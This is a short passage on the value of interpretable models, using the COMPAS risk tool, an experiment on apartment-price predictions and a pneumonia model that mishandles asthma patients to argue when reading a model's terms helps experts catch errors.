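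Being able to read a model can help someone who knows a fact that the model leaves out. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges are unaware of this. A judge who could read the model would know to consider the seriousness of the crime separately. But this may not happen in practice. In experiments on apartment prices by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw the model's coefficients were no better at correcting an obvious mistake, and often worse.

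The case for the readable model is stronger when an expert can find one error that affects many patients, such as the asthma term in the pneumonia model. If 500 of the 10,000 patients have asthma and the model would wrongly send a fifth of them home, that is 100 dangerous mistakes, equal to a full percentage point of accuracy, and each is worse than keeping a healthy patient in overnight. Testing would not reveal them, because the asthma patients in the test set received special care. A doctor who reads the asthma term before the hospital starts using the model can prevent all 100.
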